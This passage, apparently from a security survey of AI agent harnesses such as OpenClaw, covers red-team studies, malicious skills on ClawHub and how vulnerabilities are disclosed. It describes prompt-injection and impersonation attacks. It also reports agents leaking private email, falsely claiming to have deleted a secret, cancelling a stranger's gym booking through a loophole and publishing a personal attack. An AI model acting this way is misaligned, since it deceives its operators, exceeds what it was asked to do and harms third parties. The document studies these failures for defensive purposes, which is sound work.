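Anthropic's early limits on scheduled work depended partly on the user's computer. Willison noted in February that scheduled tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. Closing the laptop was therefore a crude but dependable way to stop the schedule. This did not restrict what a running task could do, and someone who wanted a report at six in the morning had to leave the computer on overnight. OpenClaw's gateway, by contrast, is meant to run all the time, and many people put it on a rented server or a spare computer for that reason.

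Claude Code and OpenClaw differ in who can send instructions remotely. Claude Code users can sign in to their Anthropic account on a phone and continue a session running on their own computer, without maintaining a list of permitted senders or exposing a gateway to the internet. OpenClaw accepts instructions through many messaging services, which is much of its appeal, but each service adds another way to misidentify the sender.

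Claude Code's approval rules and Codex's sandbox also apply to background agents, whereas an OpenClaw operator has to set up comparable limits.

### What happened in Agents of Chaos

Shapira and colleagues set up six OpenClaw agents with email accounts and access to Discord. Four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine with unrestricted shell access, and some had administrator rights. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make them fail.

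The paper describes eleven cases in which the researchers succeeded and five in which the agents resisted. The researchers wanted to show that certain failures could happen, and they didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

Several agents gave private information to people who had no right to it. One refused to reveal a Social Security number when a researcher asked for it directly, then supplied the full email containing it, along with bank and medical details. Another gave a researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, and later the text of nine of them.

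Whether the agent recognized an impostor depended on the conversation. When a researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's, the agent noticed that the account number was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private chat, without access to the earlier exchange, it accepted the same person as its owner. It then deleted its memory and settings files and gave the researcher administrative control. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent account number in the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services that lack a reliable account number.

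Some agents falsely reported what they had done. A researcher asked one to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after asking for confirmation it reset its whole mail setup. It then said the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The owner had to reinstall the agent's email access.

Other failures wasted resources. Two agents told to respond to each other kept doing so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the units of text that providers charge for). That costs little at ordinary prices, but nobody had set an end point for the exchange. In another test, about ten emails with large attachments disabled a mail server.

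The agents did better against requests that looked like attacks. They rejected instructions hidden in encoded text or images, and fake administrator commands. One refused to forge the sender of an email, and another refused to edit stored messages directly, though it had the technical access. One agent also warned another that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both.

In one of these successes, the agents' reasoning was poor. A researcher claimed to be the real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Two agents correctly dismissed the claim, but they checked it by asking that same account, and an impostor would have given them the same answer.

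The contrast suggests that the agents judged requests mainly by whether they sounded harmful, and much less by whether the person was entitled to make them. Shapira and colleagues say the agents had no reliable way to track whom they served and who else their actions affected. A filter for hostile text would have missed the request for the emails because its wording was ordinary.

### The maintainers' reply

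Steinberger objected that the researchers had removed OpenClaw's protections and then presented the results as normal. He is partly right. The paper confirms that the agents had no restrictions on their tools, but it reports administrator rights only "in some cases". OpenClaw says the whole experiment ran in "sudo mode", meaning with those rights.

The February version of the paper already disclosed these settings and called them the project's own choices, but it did not say plainly how far they departed from the defaults. The later version adds that they were "in contrast to the default settings", that the setup did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations, and that OpenClaw is not meant for several users who don't trust each other. The last point matters most, and a reader of the first version could easily have missed it.

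The complaint about sandboxing also needs qualifying. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the researchers' personal computers, but each agent's shell, mail and memory were all on one machine. A sandbox inside that machine could have limited some of the damage, but ordinary users don't get one by default either.

Many of the failures could have happened even with the removed protections in place. An agent can forward an email, for example, without administrator rights or a shell. Most of the cases depended on people other than the owner messaging the agents, and allowing this breaks the rule of one trust boundary. The study is therefore good evidence of what can happen when an operator ignores that rule, but weak evidence about one person using a private agent.

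How much this matters depends on how often operators ignore it. According to Gadget Review's *AI Agents Crumble Under Guilt Trips, Northeastern Study Reveals*, the researchers replied to Steinberger that real users often bypass permission prompts. This supports their choice of loose settings but doesn't show that users give strangers access to their agents, and there is no good count of how many do. OpenClaw does not prevent an operator from adding an agent to a chat full of strangers, and version 2.0's team features make larger groups of users more likely.

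### Actions nobody asked for

In three other cases, the only person giving instructions was the operator, and the agent still did something the operator had not requested.

In the best known case, a man named Andrew, who works in the AI industry, asked OpenClaw to book classes at an Australian gym. The agent reported that it could book further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an ABC News passage in which the agent replied that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and that it had tested this by successfully cancelling for the first person in line. Andrew asked it to reverse the change, but it could not, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

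Andrew had asked the agent for a better place in the queue, or arguably only whether one was possible, but he had not asked it to remove anyone. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, called this specification gaming, in which an agent reaches a goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. It advised people to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to approve actions that affect other users. The gym's software was also at fault, since any customer with some technical skill could apparently have cancelled other people's places.

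The story is based on Andrew's account. Neither Anthropic, whose model the agent used, nor the developer of the booking software had responded to requests for comment when Engadget wrote about it, and some of Schneier's readers doubted that it had happened. Reports also differ on how far ahead the agent could book. In the ABC passage it could book several weeks ahead, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says it booked classes months beyond the limit.

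Jack Luo, a computer science student in California, gave his agent a much vaguer task. He wanted to explore what OpenClaw could do, so he told the agent to join Moltbook, the social network for agents, and other platforms. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents look for partners on their owners' behalf, and began screening candidates. Luo told the news agency AFP, in a report The Star published as *Hot bots* (2026), that he had not expected this and that the profile didn't show who he really was. His instruction covered "other platforms", so the agent may have stayed within its literal terms, but a person would probably have asked before signing him up for a dating site.

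AFP also found a popular MoltMatch profile that used photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model, without her consent. Chong had no AI agent, and an academic AFP consulted thought a person had probably linked one to a fake account, so this looks more like human misuse than an agent acting on its own.

The third case harmed someone who had never dealt with the operator. An agent called MJ Rathbun offered code to Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains it, rejected the code, and the agent published a personal attack on him. The operator later came forward anonymously and said they had wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Decoder reports that the operator apologised and denied commissioning the attack or reading it before publication.

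In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says the agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh, because the agent was free to publish. The operator also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator left the agent running for six days after the hit piece appeared, and Shambaugh could not ask for it to be turned off because he did not know who the operator was.

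## Skills and plugins written by strangers

An operator who installs a skill lets its author instruct the agent, often without knowing who the author is. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 68,096 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, on July 14, 2026. The registry almost doubled between March and June, but by May authors were adding far fewer skills than at the March peak. About 78% of the skills listed in June had no stars or comments, so an operator usually can't learn much from earlier users.

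### From the registry to the model

Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, divide a skill into three layers: a description of what it does and when to use it, the instructions themselves, and supporting files such as scripts and templates. A skill reaches an OpenClaw agent in four steps:

1. The author uploads the skill to ClawHub or links to its source. In early February any GitHub account more than a week old could publish freely, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*.
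2. The operator installs it, which puts its files on the agent's machine.
3. When the description seems to fit a task, the agent loads the full instructions into the model's context.
4. The model follows the instructions by calling the harness's ordinary tools.

The harness runs a skill's commands with the user's own permissions, and Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw gives a skill's text the same level of trust as the operator's. A weather skill can therefore reach the same files as an email skill. Approval rules and a sandbox would limit both, but OpenClaw enables neither by default.

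### Harm without malicious code

For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) downloaded 48,682 skills from ClawHub's public mirror in March. They found executable code in only 44.3% of them, and the rest consist entirely of text. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed a smaller registry for that month, with 33,399 listings.

Antivirus software mostly looks for known malicious files, and code scanners look for dangerous operations. Neither is good at catching plain English instructions for an agent to misuse tools it already has.

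Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, found two such skills on ClawHub in the spring. One was advertised as a tool for comparing banks and brokerages for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the author's website before answering any question, then use the list's referral links in its answer, so the author earned money from what looked like neutral advice. The other contained instructions for agents to pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator would then buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents.

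A scanner can search a skill's text for suspicious requests, but honest skills make many of the same ones. A skill that summarises email, for example, has to send the summary somewhere. *ClawHub Security Signals*, by Koc, Erichsen and colleagues, reports that 1,196 skills ClawHub considered clean and 996 it considered suspicious had warnings about sending data out. To tell honest skills from harmful ones, a reviewer has to ask whether the author disclosed the transfer and whether the skill's purpose requires it.

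A skill's instructions can also change after the skill has been checked. If a skill tells the agent to fetch further instructions from a website, whoever controls the website can replace them. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) describes a June demonstration in which a security company got a harmless-looking skill into popular marketplaces. After the skill passed every check, the company changed the content it linked to. Moltbook, the social network for agents, openly used a similar arrangement. Its skill told agents to check regularly for a new version of their instructions, so Moltbook's operator could redirect all of them at once.

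### The ClawHavoc campaign

At the start of February 2026, the security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov carried out the audit with an OpenClaw agent that had been installing new skills regularly. Koi wrote its report in the agent's voice but says Yomtov validated every finding.

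Most of the skills posed as popular types of tools, including cryptocurrency tools (111 skills), YouTube utilities (57) and trading bots for a prediction market (34). Another 29 had names close to "ClawHub", to catch people who mistyped it. The documentation looked professional but told users to install a "prerequisite" that was malware.

On Macs the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals SSH keys, Telegram sessions, documents, passwords from the system keychain and browsers, and data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Windows users got a trojan that recorded their keystrokes. Some of the instructions were for the user, rather than the agent, to run the installer. A sandbox around the agent doesn't protect the user then, because the malware runs outside it.

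The remaining six skills worked differently. Two were functioning search tools with a backdoor hidden in the code. One was disguised as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's file of keys to an outside address.

Within days, ClawHub added a way for users to report skills, according to Secure Blink, but removing a listing did not stop attackers from publishing it again. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports that ClawHub took down a fake copy of its own command-line tool on February 3, but a renamed variant stayed up and reached nearly 100 installations.

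### Why the counts differ

Published figures for malicious skills in early 2026 range from 76 to 1,467. Both figures come from the security company Snyk. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Snyk researchers Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues examined 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, an independent directory.

| Number | Counted by | Date in 2026 | What it counted |
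|---|---|---|---|
| 341 | Koi | About February 1 | Malicious skills among all 2,857 on ClawHub |
| 824 | Koi | February 16 | Malicious skills after ClawHub had grown past 10,700 |
| 1,184 | Antiy, as reported by VPNCentral | By February 5 | Malicious packages linked to 12 accounts |
| 76 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February | Skills confirmed as malicious by hand |
| 534 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February | Skills with at least one critical security issue |
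| 1,467 | Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | February | Skills with security issues, including many that are not malicious |

The headline of Snyk (2026) calls the 1,467 flagged skills "malicious payloads", but the company's own research contradicts this. The scanners also flagged skills that read outside web pages or have access to money, and many of those are legitimate. The headline also reports prompt injection in 36% of skills, but that is roughly the share flagged for any reason. The scanner for prompt injection flagged only 2.6% of the skills on ClawHub.

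Antiy's count is harder to reconcile with Koi's because it is higher than the figure Koi gave eleven days later. Antiy may have included packages that ClawHub had already removed. Koi's 341 is the most useful number for the start of February because it covers the whole registry at a known time. None of the counts measures how many people ran the malware.

### Cisco's test of one skill

Chang, Narajala and Habler, security researchers at Cisco, ran a third-party skill called "What Would Elon Do?" in OpenClaw early in the year. The skill instructed the agent to send data to its author's server without the user noticing, and to ignore its own safety guidelines. Cisco's free scanner reported nine problems in the skill, two critical and five of high severity, and the researchers concluded that OpenClaw "fails decisively".

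The nine findings describe the skill's files. OpenClaw's own failing was that it ran the skill. Cisco doesn't name the model or give the number of attempts, so the test shows that a skill like this can succeed, but not how often.

Chang and colleagues also report that someone had inflated the skill's popularity until it ranked first in the registry. This matters because users concentrate on popular skills. Xiong and Zhang found that the top 10% received 47% of all downloads. Inflated numbers also make later reports harder to interpret. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* described attackers who copied existing skills and added malicious code later. One family of copies had 1.7 million downloads, but the number of people affected could be much smaller.

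### Checks and moderation on ClawHub

After the February reports, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, which combines the results of about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. It also began using its own system, ClawScan, in which a language model weighs all the evidence and gives a verdict. On June 1 ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector now checks skills for risky instructions and excessive permissions. The November version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* adds A.I.G, a scanner from Tencent, and no longer lists VirusTotal as part of the public audit, though ClawHub may still use VirusTotal internally.

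Each finished audit gives a skill one of four labels: "Pass", "Review", "Warn" or "Malicious". A separate risk level describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. A legitimate skill that publishes posts from a user's account might get "Review" and medium risk. OpenClaw warns that even a "Pass" does not guarantee that a skill is safe.

OpenClaw prohibits obfuscated install commands, undeclared requests for secrets and the bulk publishing of low-effort skills. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, moderators can hide or quarantine a listing, revoke a release or ban an account. Authors who think a flag is wrong can request a new scan or appeal. ClawHub does not repair flaws in other people's skills, so users have to report those to the author. As of May, digital signing was only a proposal, though it could let users confirm that a skill had not changed since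 its check.

Moderation appears to remove most malicious skills eventually. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among the 66,157 listed on April 20. By July 15, only 23 of them were still identifiable in the registry, all labeled "malicious" or "suspicious". But removing a skill from ClawHub does not by itself delete it from the machines of people who installed it.

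### Missed threats and false alarms

Unit 42 found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May, including the two that relied on deceptive instructions. Two others delivered password-stealing malware in almost the same way as ClawHavoc, and one of those had a "Pass". The fifth contained a file too large for many scanners to read. After Unit 42 reported them, OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts.

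The scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, compared VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a program that searches for risky code patterns across 67,453 skills on May 31. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry, but all three flagged only 468. The researchers explain that each tool examines different evidence and argue for using several together.

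SkillSpector had results for only 14 of the 206 skills that ClawScan finally classified as malicious, and it flagged all 14. Koc and colleagues treat the low number of flags as a sign that SkillSpector detects a different kind of risk, but the number reflects missing results for the other 192 skills and is little evidence of what the tool can detect.

Xiong and Zhang compared the registry's scanners with human judgement. Two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing the scan results. The best scanner flagged about 61% of the skills that the annotators thought needed review, and the worst about 22%. Xiong and Zhang had exact files for only 276 skills to choose from, so the rates may differ for the whole registry.

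Making the scanners more sensitive would also produce more false alarms, which already take up much of the moderators' time. OpenClaw reported in the spring that its team had closed more than 700 ClawHub moderation issues in a month. About 460 of these, or around two in three, were requests for a new scan from authors whose honest skills the automated check had flagged in error. The check's error rate can't be calculated from these figures, because authors have little reason to appeal a correct flag and some wrongly flagged authors may never complain.

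False alarms can also make users ignore warnings. On May 31, ClawScan rated 37.8% of all skills "suspicious", including some legitimate skills with poorly explained permissions. One was a television controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer, whose description did not make clear some of the ways it could receive commands. The flag was reasonable, but a user who sees it on more than a third of the registry may stop reading the details, as people do with approval prompts.

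Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend blocking any skill with a critical finding until a person has reviewed it. This would have blocked 13.4% of the skills in their February sample. At the same rate, ClawHub's July listings would have needed about 9,000 manual reviews, far more than the team's monthly total of moderation issues. ClawHub could make the task manageable by reviewing only new or widely used skills, but attackers can inflate download counts.

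### Flaws in honest skills

A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. It may leak credentials by accident or contain flaws that an attacker can exploit through the agent. Li and colleagues looked for such flaws, excluding deliberate malware. Among skills whose outside code they could check, 49.6% used a version with a publicly known flaw. But the agent's input could reach the vulnerable code in only 3.0% of the affected skills, so most of these flaws pose little immediate danger.

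Flaws in code that skill authors wrote themselves were rarer but easier to exploit. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills that could run text supplied by the agent as a command or code. They tested 22 such flaws in a sandbox and successfully exploited 21.

Li and colleagues then gave a live agent hostile text to read while it used 200 of the flagged skills. The agent ran the attacker's command in 48.5% of cases, but almost always in its own shell before the skill had started. The attack reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0% of cases, so correcting the skills would have prevented few of these attacks. They recommend that harnesses stop passing a skill's inputs through a shell, which would protect users without waiting for thousands of authors to fix their skills.

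### The same skills in lab-built harnesses

Lab-built harnesses also depend on skills written by strangers. Barbaste and colleagues found that nine of the eleven harnesses they studied support the common skill format. Codex has a marketplace for plugins, which are larger packages of extensions, and OpenHands can read plugins made for Claude Code. A shared format saves skill authors work, but it also lets an attacker reach users of several harnesses with one skill.

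Since July 2026, attackers have published fake "improved" versions of popular coding skills. In *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer*, Zahn names Claude Code users among the targets. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the security company AIR found 487 public code repositories still carrying the malware on November 26. Of these, 413 were forks, and 20 were real developers' projects that the attacker had altered with a stolen login token. One of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, where it had passed three security audits.

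In February, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues among the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh. They cautioned against comparing this with their results for all of ClawHub, because they had not scanned the rest of skills.sh. A directory's most popular entries can be much safer than its newest ones.

Lab-built harnesses differ more in what happens after a skill is installed. If a skill tells the agent to download and run a program, OpenClaw's defaults allow it, while Codex and Gemini CLI (as of July) ask the user first and Claude Code's reviewer blocks it. The stricter defaults would have made ClawHavoc harder to carry out through an agent, but they may help less against the fake coding skills, which already contained the malicious program.

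Barbaste and colleagues also describe trust tiers, which let a harness such as Hermes treat skills from known sources differently from skills written by strangers. Tiers work only while the known source stays secure, so they would not have protected users of the 20 projects that the attacker changed with a stolen token. The skills that Hermes writes for itself do not go through a registry's checks.

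Some harnesses now support mobile device management, the software that employers use to control settings on staff computers. A company's administrator can use it to set limits that employees cannot loosen. A freelancer or hobbyist who installs the same harness has no administrator and must judge each skill alone.

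## How vulnerabilities are found, disclosed and fixed

Moderators can remove a malicious skill from a registry, but a flaw in the harness itself stays on each operator's machine until the operator installs a corrected version. Before the maintainers release one, somebody has to find the problem and convince them that it is a flaw.

### From report to update

OpenClaw asks researchers to report flaws privately, by email or through GitHub, and to publish nothing until there is a fix. Around March 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* required eight items in each report, including steps to reproduce the problem, evidence of harm and advice on fixing it. For the fastest answer, researchers also had to name the exact lines of code, test a current version and explain which trust boundary the flaw crossed. OpenClaw had no budget for rewards and told researchers that the best way to help was to send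 code changes.

Maintainers then triage each report, deciding whether it describes a real flaw and whether somebody has already reported it. On OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger wrote that a security report used to mean stopping all other work to reproduce the problem, fix it and release the fix. He wrote that this was annoying five times a year, but fifteen reports a day broke the process.

OpenClaw's Telegram adapter let operators list permitted senders by username, but a Telegram user can give up a username, and anyone who then claimed it would gain the same access. Suwansathit and colleagues compared the code before and after the fix. The maintainers removed the username check, so OpenClaw now recognizes senders only by Telegram's permanent account number. They also reversed an automated test that had confirmed username matching worked, so that it now confirms OpenClaw blocks senders who match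 only by username. Finally, they wrote a repair command that replaces the usernames in an operator's settings with account numbers, because the update would otherwise have locked out people the operator had already approved.

The fix then goes into a release. Steinberger used to publish releases alone, but by the spring he shared the work with a foundation employee, and each release went through scripted checks and a sign-off. The maintainers also publish an advisory, which other organisations may add to their catalogues. For example, the public vulnerability database GCVE has an OpenClaw record, supplied by the security company VulnCheck, that links to the project's advisory and the corrected code.

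Security advisories follow a format designed for ordinary software. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 that mentioned language-model components. The standard fields recorded the affected package, versions, severity and type of weakness, but not whether the model played any part. An operator who sees only "command injection" in those fields cannot tell whether an attacker needs a login or only has to get the agent to read an email. The paper also cites earlier research showing that GitHub's review process can delay useful information about a flaw.

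The last step, installing the update, is up to the operator. Attackers can learn about the flaw from a published advisory, so a gateway that nobody updates can be in more danger after the fix is released than before.

### What OpenClaw does not count as a vulnerability

OpenClaw rejects reports of prompt injection unless the attack also gets past a policy, a login or a sandbox. Suppose a stranger sends an email that tricks an agent into forwarding the operator's bank statements. OpenClaw would close the report without action if the operator had allowed the agent to read and send mail, because no check failed. It would accept the report if the attack had bypassed the operator's block on sending mail.

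An advisory in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, describes an OpenClaw flaw that was treated as a vulnerability. OpenClaw had a guard meant to stop the model from changing protected settings, but the maintainers kept the list of those settings by hand, and it became incomplete as they added new ones. An attacker who influenced the model could therefore have changed how OpenClaw ran commands or forwarded credentials, and the changes could have survived a restart. The maintainers could fix the guard even though they could not stop hostile text from influencing the model.

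The March policy also excluded:

- harm done by a plugin that the operator had chosen to install;
- operators on one gateway seeing each other's data;
- weaknesses that follow from turning on a setting labelled "dangerous";
- gateways that the operator had exposed to the public internet;
- commands that run directly on the machine because the sandbox is off.

Maintainers have good reasons for such rules. No patch can make a model immune to hostile text, and without a limit, people could report each new wording of an attack separately. Answering those reports would leave maintainers less time to fix flaws such as a broken login check.

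But the rules also make the number of reported vulnerabilities depend on a framework's defaults. A researcher can report a sandbox bypass only if there is a sandbox. Pi has almost no permission checks to bypass, which would keep its advisory count low without making it safer. Under OpenClaw's rules, the operator is responsible when an agent forwards bank statements, and many operators will not know that.

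### The labs' rules

Anthropic pays for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes. Under its policy of May 7, 2026, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. It requires a working demonstration and may close false reports from scanners or AI. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse.

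Under the policy, if a Claude Code user turns on automatic approval of file edits and other software then runs a file the agent changed, Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility. In the same policy, Anthropic said it was working on a broad fix for flaws that let commands bypass Claude Code's approval prompt. It still accepted reports of such flaws but warned that it would probably close them as duplicates if the fix covered them. Fixing the shared cause makes sense, but it may leave some individual flaws without a public record.

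Claude Code's documentation makes users responsible for checking commands before approving them. Anthropic's test of approval prompts suggests that many users cannot do this reliably.

TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* describes how a researcher known as Wunderwuzzi used prompt injection to make Claude upload a user's private data to the researcher's account. Anthropic first classed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security flaw, but later accepted that data leaks of this kind belong in its security programme.

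OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty for safety problems in March. It covers prompt injection by a third party if the attack makes an agent leak sensitive data or do something harmful and works at least half the time. SecurityWeek lists Codex among the products covered. OpenAI therefore accepts some attacks that OpenClaw would reject because they cross no technical boundary. The 50% threshold still excludes attacks that could matter, because somebody who can send an agent many emails may need only one to work.

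A company may also confirm a flaw but reject the report as outside its bounty programme. On February 24, the Zero Day Initiative (2026), which passes researchers' findings to software makers, reported a way to escape Codex's sandbox. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour by April 6. A week later it rejected the report as outside the programme and said the flaw did not affect the default Codex product. The Zero Day Initiative replied that it wanted a date for the fix, not a reward, and on April 17 it gave notice that it would publish the flaw without a fix. People who use an unusual setup still need a fix or a warning, even though the company may reasonably decline to pay for reports of flaws in it.

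Google's reward programme sorts its AI products into three tiers. According to SecurityWeek, the largest rewards, $20,000, are for attacks that change a victim's account or data in flagship products, such as Search and the Gemini apps. Jules, Google's coding agent, is in the middle tier. Gemini CLI seems to fit best in the lowest tier, which covers other AI integrations with some exceptions. If so, researchers would have less reason to spend time on it than on the Gemini apps.

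### OpenClaw's record to April 2026

OpenClaw received 1,309 security reports between January 10 and April 30, about twelve a day. It published 535 as advisories and rejected 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical (87%) and published the other 14, while it rejected about 54% of the reports not labelled critical.

Steinberger blames the difference on incentives, since a frightening title brings a researcher more credit than a fix does. His examples include reports that plugins can run code and that someone who already has the gateway's password can misuse it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had the same problem as OpenClaw. In January they ended their bounty programme after receiving too many reports that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could use.

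The rejection rate reflects OpenClaw's own judgement under its own rules. Many of the 746 reports were probably worthless by any standard. Others may have described real dangers that OpenClaw leaves to the operator to handle, and the totals do not show how many.

The 470 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues studied arrived in three waves, with 73 by February 16, another 150 by the end of that month, and 247 between March and April 15. That works out at more than twelve a day in late February and about five a day afterwards, which fits Steinberger's remark that reports had fallen. The researchers sorted the advisories by the part of OpenClaw affected:

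| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 121 | 25.7% |
| Channel adapters | 119 | 25.3% |
| Rules for approving commands | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tools, including files and the browser | 69 | 14.7% |
| Sandbox containers | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text that the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Host operating system | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model provider | 2 | 0.4% |
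| Messages between agents | 1 | 0.2% |

OpenClaw does not accept most reports of prompt injection, so the small share of advisories involving text that the model reads is not evidence that prompt injection is rare. The 28 advisories for plugins and skills also leave out almost all the malicious skills on ClawHub.

### Checks made piecemeal

Suwansathit and colleagues trace most of these flaws to OpenClaw's design, in which each part of the program applied its own rules about whom and what to trust, and no central check covered a request from beginning to end. The adapters for Nextcloud Talk, Google Chat, Discord and other services had flaws similar to the Telegram username flaw, because the developers of each adapter had chosen separately how to identify a sender. The researchers found 13 advisories for such flaws in the February data alone. One shared, well-tested identity check could have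 prevented all of these flaws.

OpenClaw's rules for approving commands had a related weakness. OpenClaw examined a command's text to decide whether it was on the allowed list, but the shell that ran the command could interpret the same text differently. Over three days in February, the maintainers fixed three flaws caused by this mismatch.

Severity scores rate each flaw separately, so they can hide the combined effect of several. Three advisories covered flaws in the gateway and the process that runs commands. Each was rated moderate or high, but together the flaws let an attacker take control of the user's machine. An operator who delayed the updates because none was rated critical would have underestimated the danger.

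A partial fix can also leave the same flaw open elsewhere. In April, Steinberger explained one such case on the forum Hacker News, in kykeonaut's thread *OpenClaw privilege escalation vulnerability*. The maintainers had fixed one route for approving new devices so that it considered the requester's own permissions. A second route used the same approval function without passing it those permissions, and the function allowed requests when the permissions were missing. Someone who already had limited access to the gateway could therefore become an administrator. Steinberger stressed that a random person on Telegram could not have done this.

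The sandbox needed a larger fix, which added 691 lines of code and removed 6. OpenClaw had been passing its container settings to Docker without checking them, so isolation depended on Docker's defaults and on nobody supplying dangerous settings.

Suwansathit and colleagues recommend a central policy check and a source label on every piece of text the model receives. OpenClaw has begun labeling messages between agents, which it used to store as if the user had typed them. If all text were labeled, a harness could refuse a dangerous command that originated from a web page. This would be hard to do well because a model may draw on several texts when it decides to call a tool.

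### The Trail of Bits review

Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, reviewed OpenClaw later in the year. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-generated summary of the project's own recap, reports 24 confirmed flaws across 27 private advisories. Two were high severity, 16 medium and 6 low, and none was critical. The reviewers used Codex to help search for flaws, and people then checked the findings. OpenClaw included the fixes in release 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term support version, so operators could get them without moving to the newest release.

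The causes are much like those that Suwansathit and colleagues described in April. Permissions got lost as an agent's request passed through several steps. Some things had more than one internal name, so OpenClaw treated them inconsistently. In other cases OpenClaw checked one resource or action and then used a different one. The review also showed that OpenClaw has to keep checking permissions during a long task, so that revoking someone's access takes effect at once.

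Months of repairs had therefore not removed the underlying problem. The lack of critical findings is encouraging, but the reviewers had limited time and may have missed a critical flaw. The review was part of Patch the Planet, a programme run by OpenAI, which sponsors OpenClaw and employs Steinberger. OpenAI therefore has an interest in a good result, but Trail of Bits is a separate company, and the 24 flaws reflect poorly on OpenClaw.

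The programme tries to avoid flooding maintainers with unchecked reports. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review each finding before a maintainer sees it, then help to write and test the fix. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs in the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 public issues across 19 projects. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets similar rules for flaws its AI finds in other people's software. People review the reports, and Anthropic suggests fixes where it can and tries to send no more reports than maintainers can handle.

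### What users report

Advisories cover only what maintainers accept as flaws. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* collected more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw-related forums on Reddit to see what worries users and developers. They used two language models to pick out 1,218 possible security reports, read all of these and kept 162. They also checked 358 GitHub issues with a security label and kept 180, because about half did not describe a concrete security problem.

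The researchers matched each report to the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and found 521 instances of 59 types of weakness. A report could count more than once.

| Kind of weakness | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of private data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe code, including skills and plugins | 61 | 11.7% |
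| Handling of secrets | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network exposure | 22 | 4.2% |
| Runaway use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Missing logs and other monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

These reports have not been confirmed as flaws. One user complained that OpenClaw had sent messages on Discord and Instagram without permission, but Akhond and colleagues did not check whether the cause was a bug, a wrong setting or a misunderstanding. Reddit users are also not typical of all operators, and people may post frightening stories more often than dull ones.

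The study is still useful because it covers harm that never becomes an advisory. For example, one user's agent got stuck retrying a task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. No attacker was involved, but the user had to pay for the tokens. The study also covers complaints about missing activity records, which operators need after an incident to find out what the agent did.

Akhond and colleagues extracted 543 pieces of advice from comments on the Reddit posts. The most common was to give the agent less access (27%), followed by isolating it (17%) and monitoring it (14%). One user suggested limiting an agent's GitHub token to proposing code changes.

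### Penetration tests of closed agents

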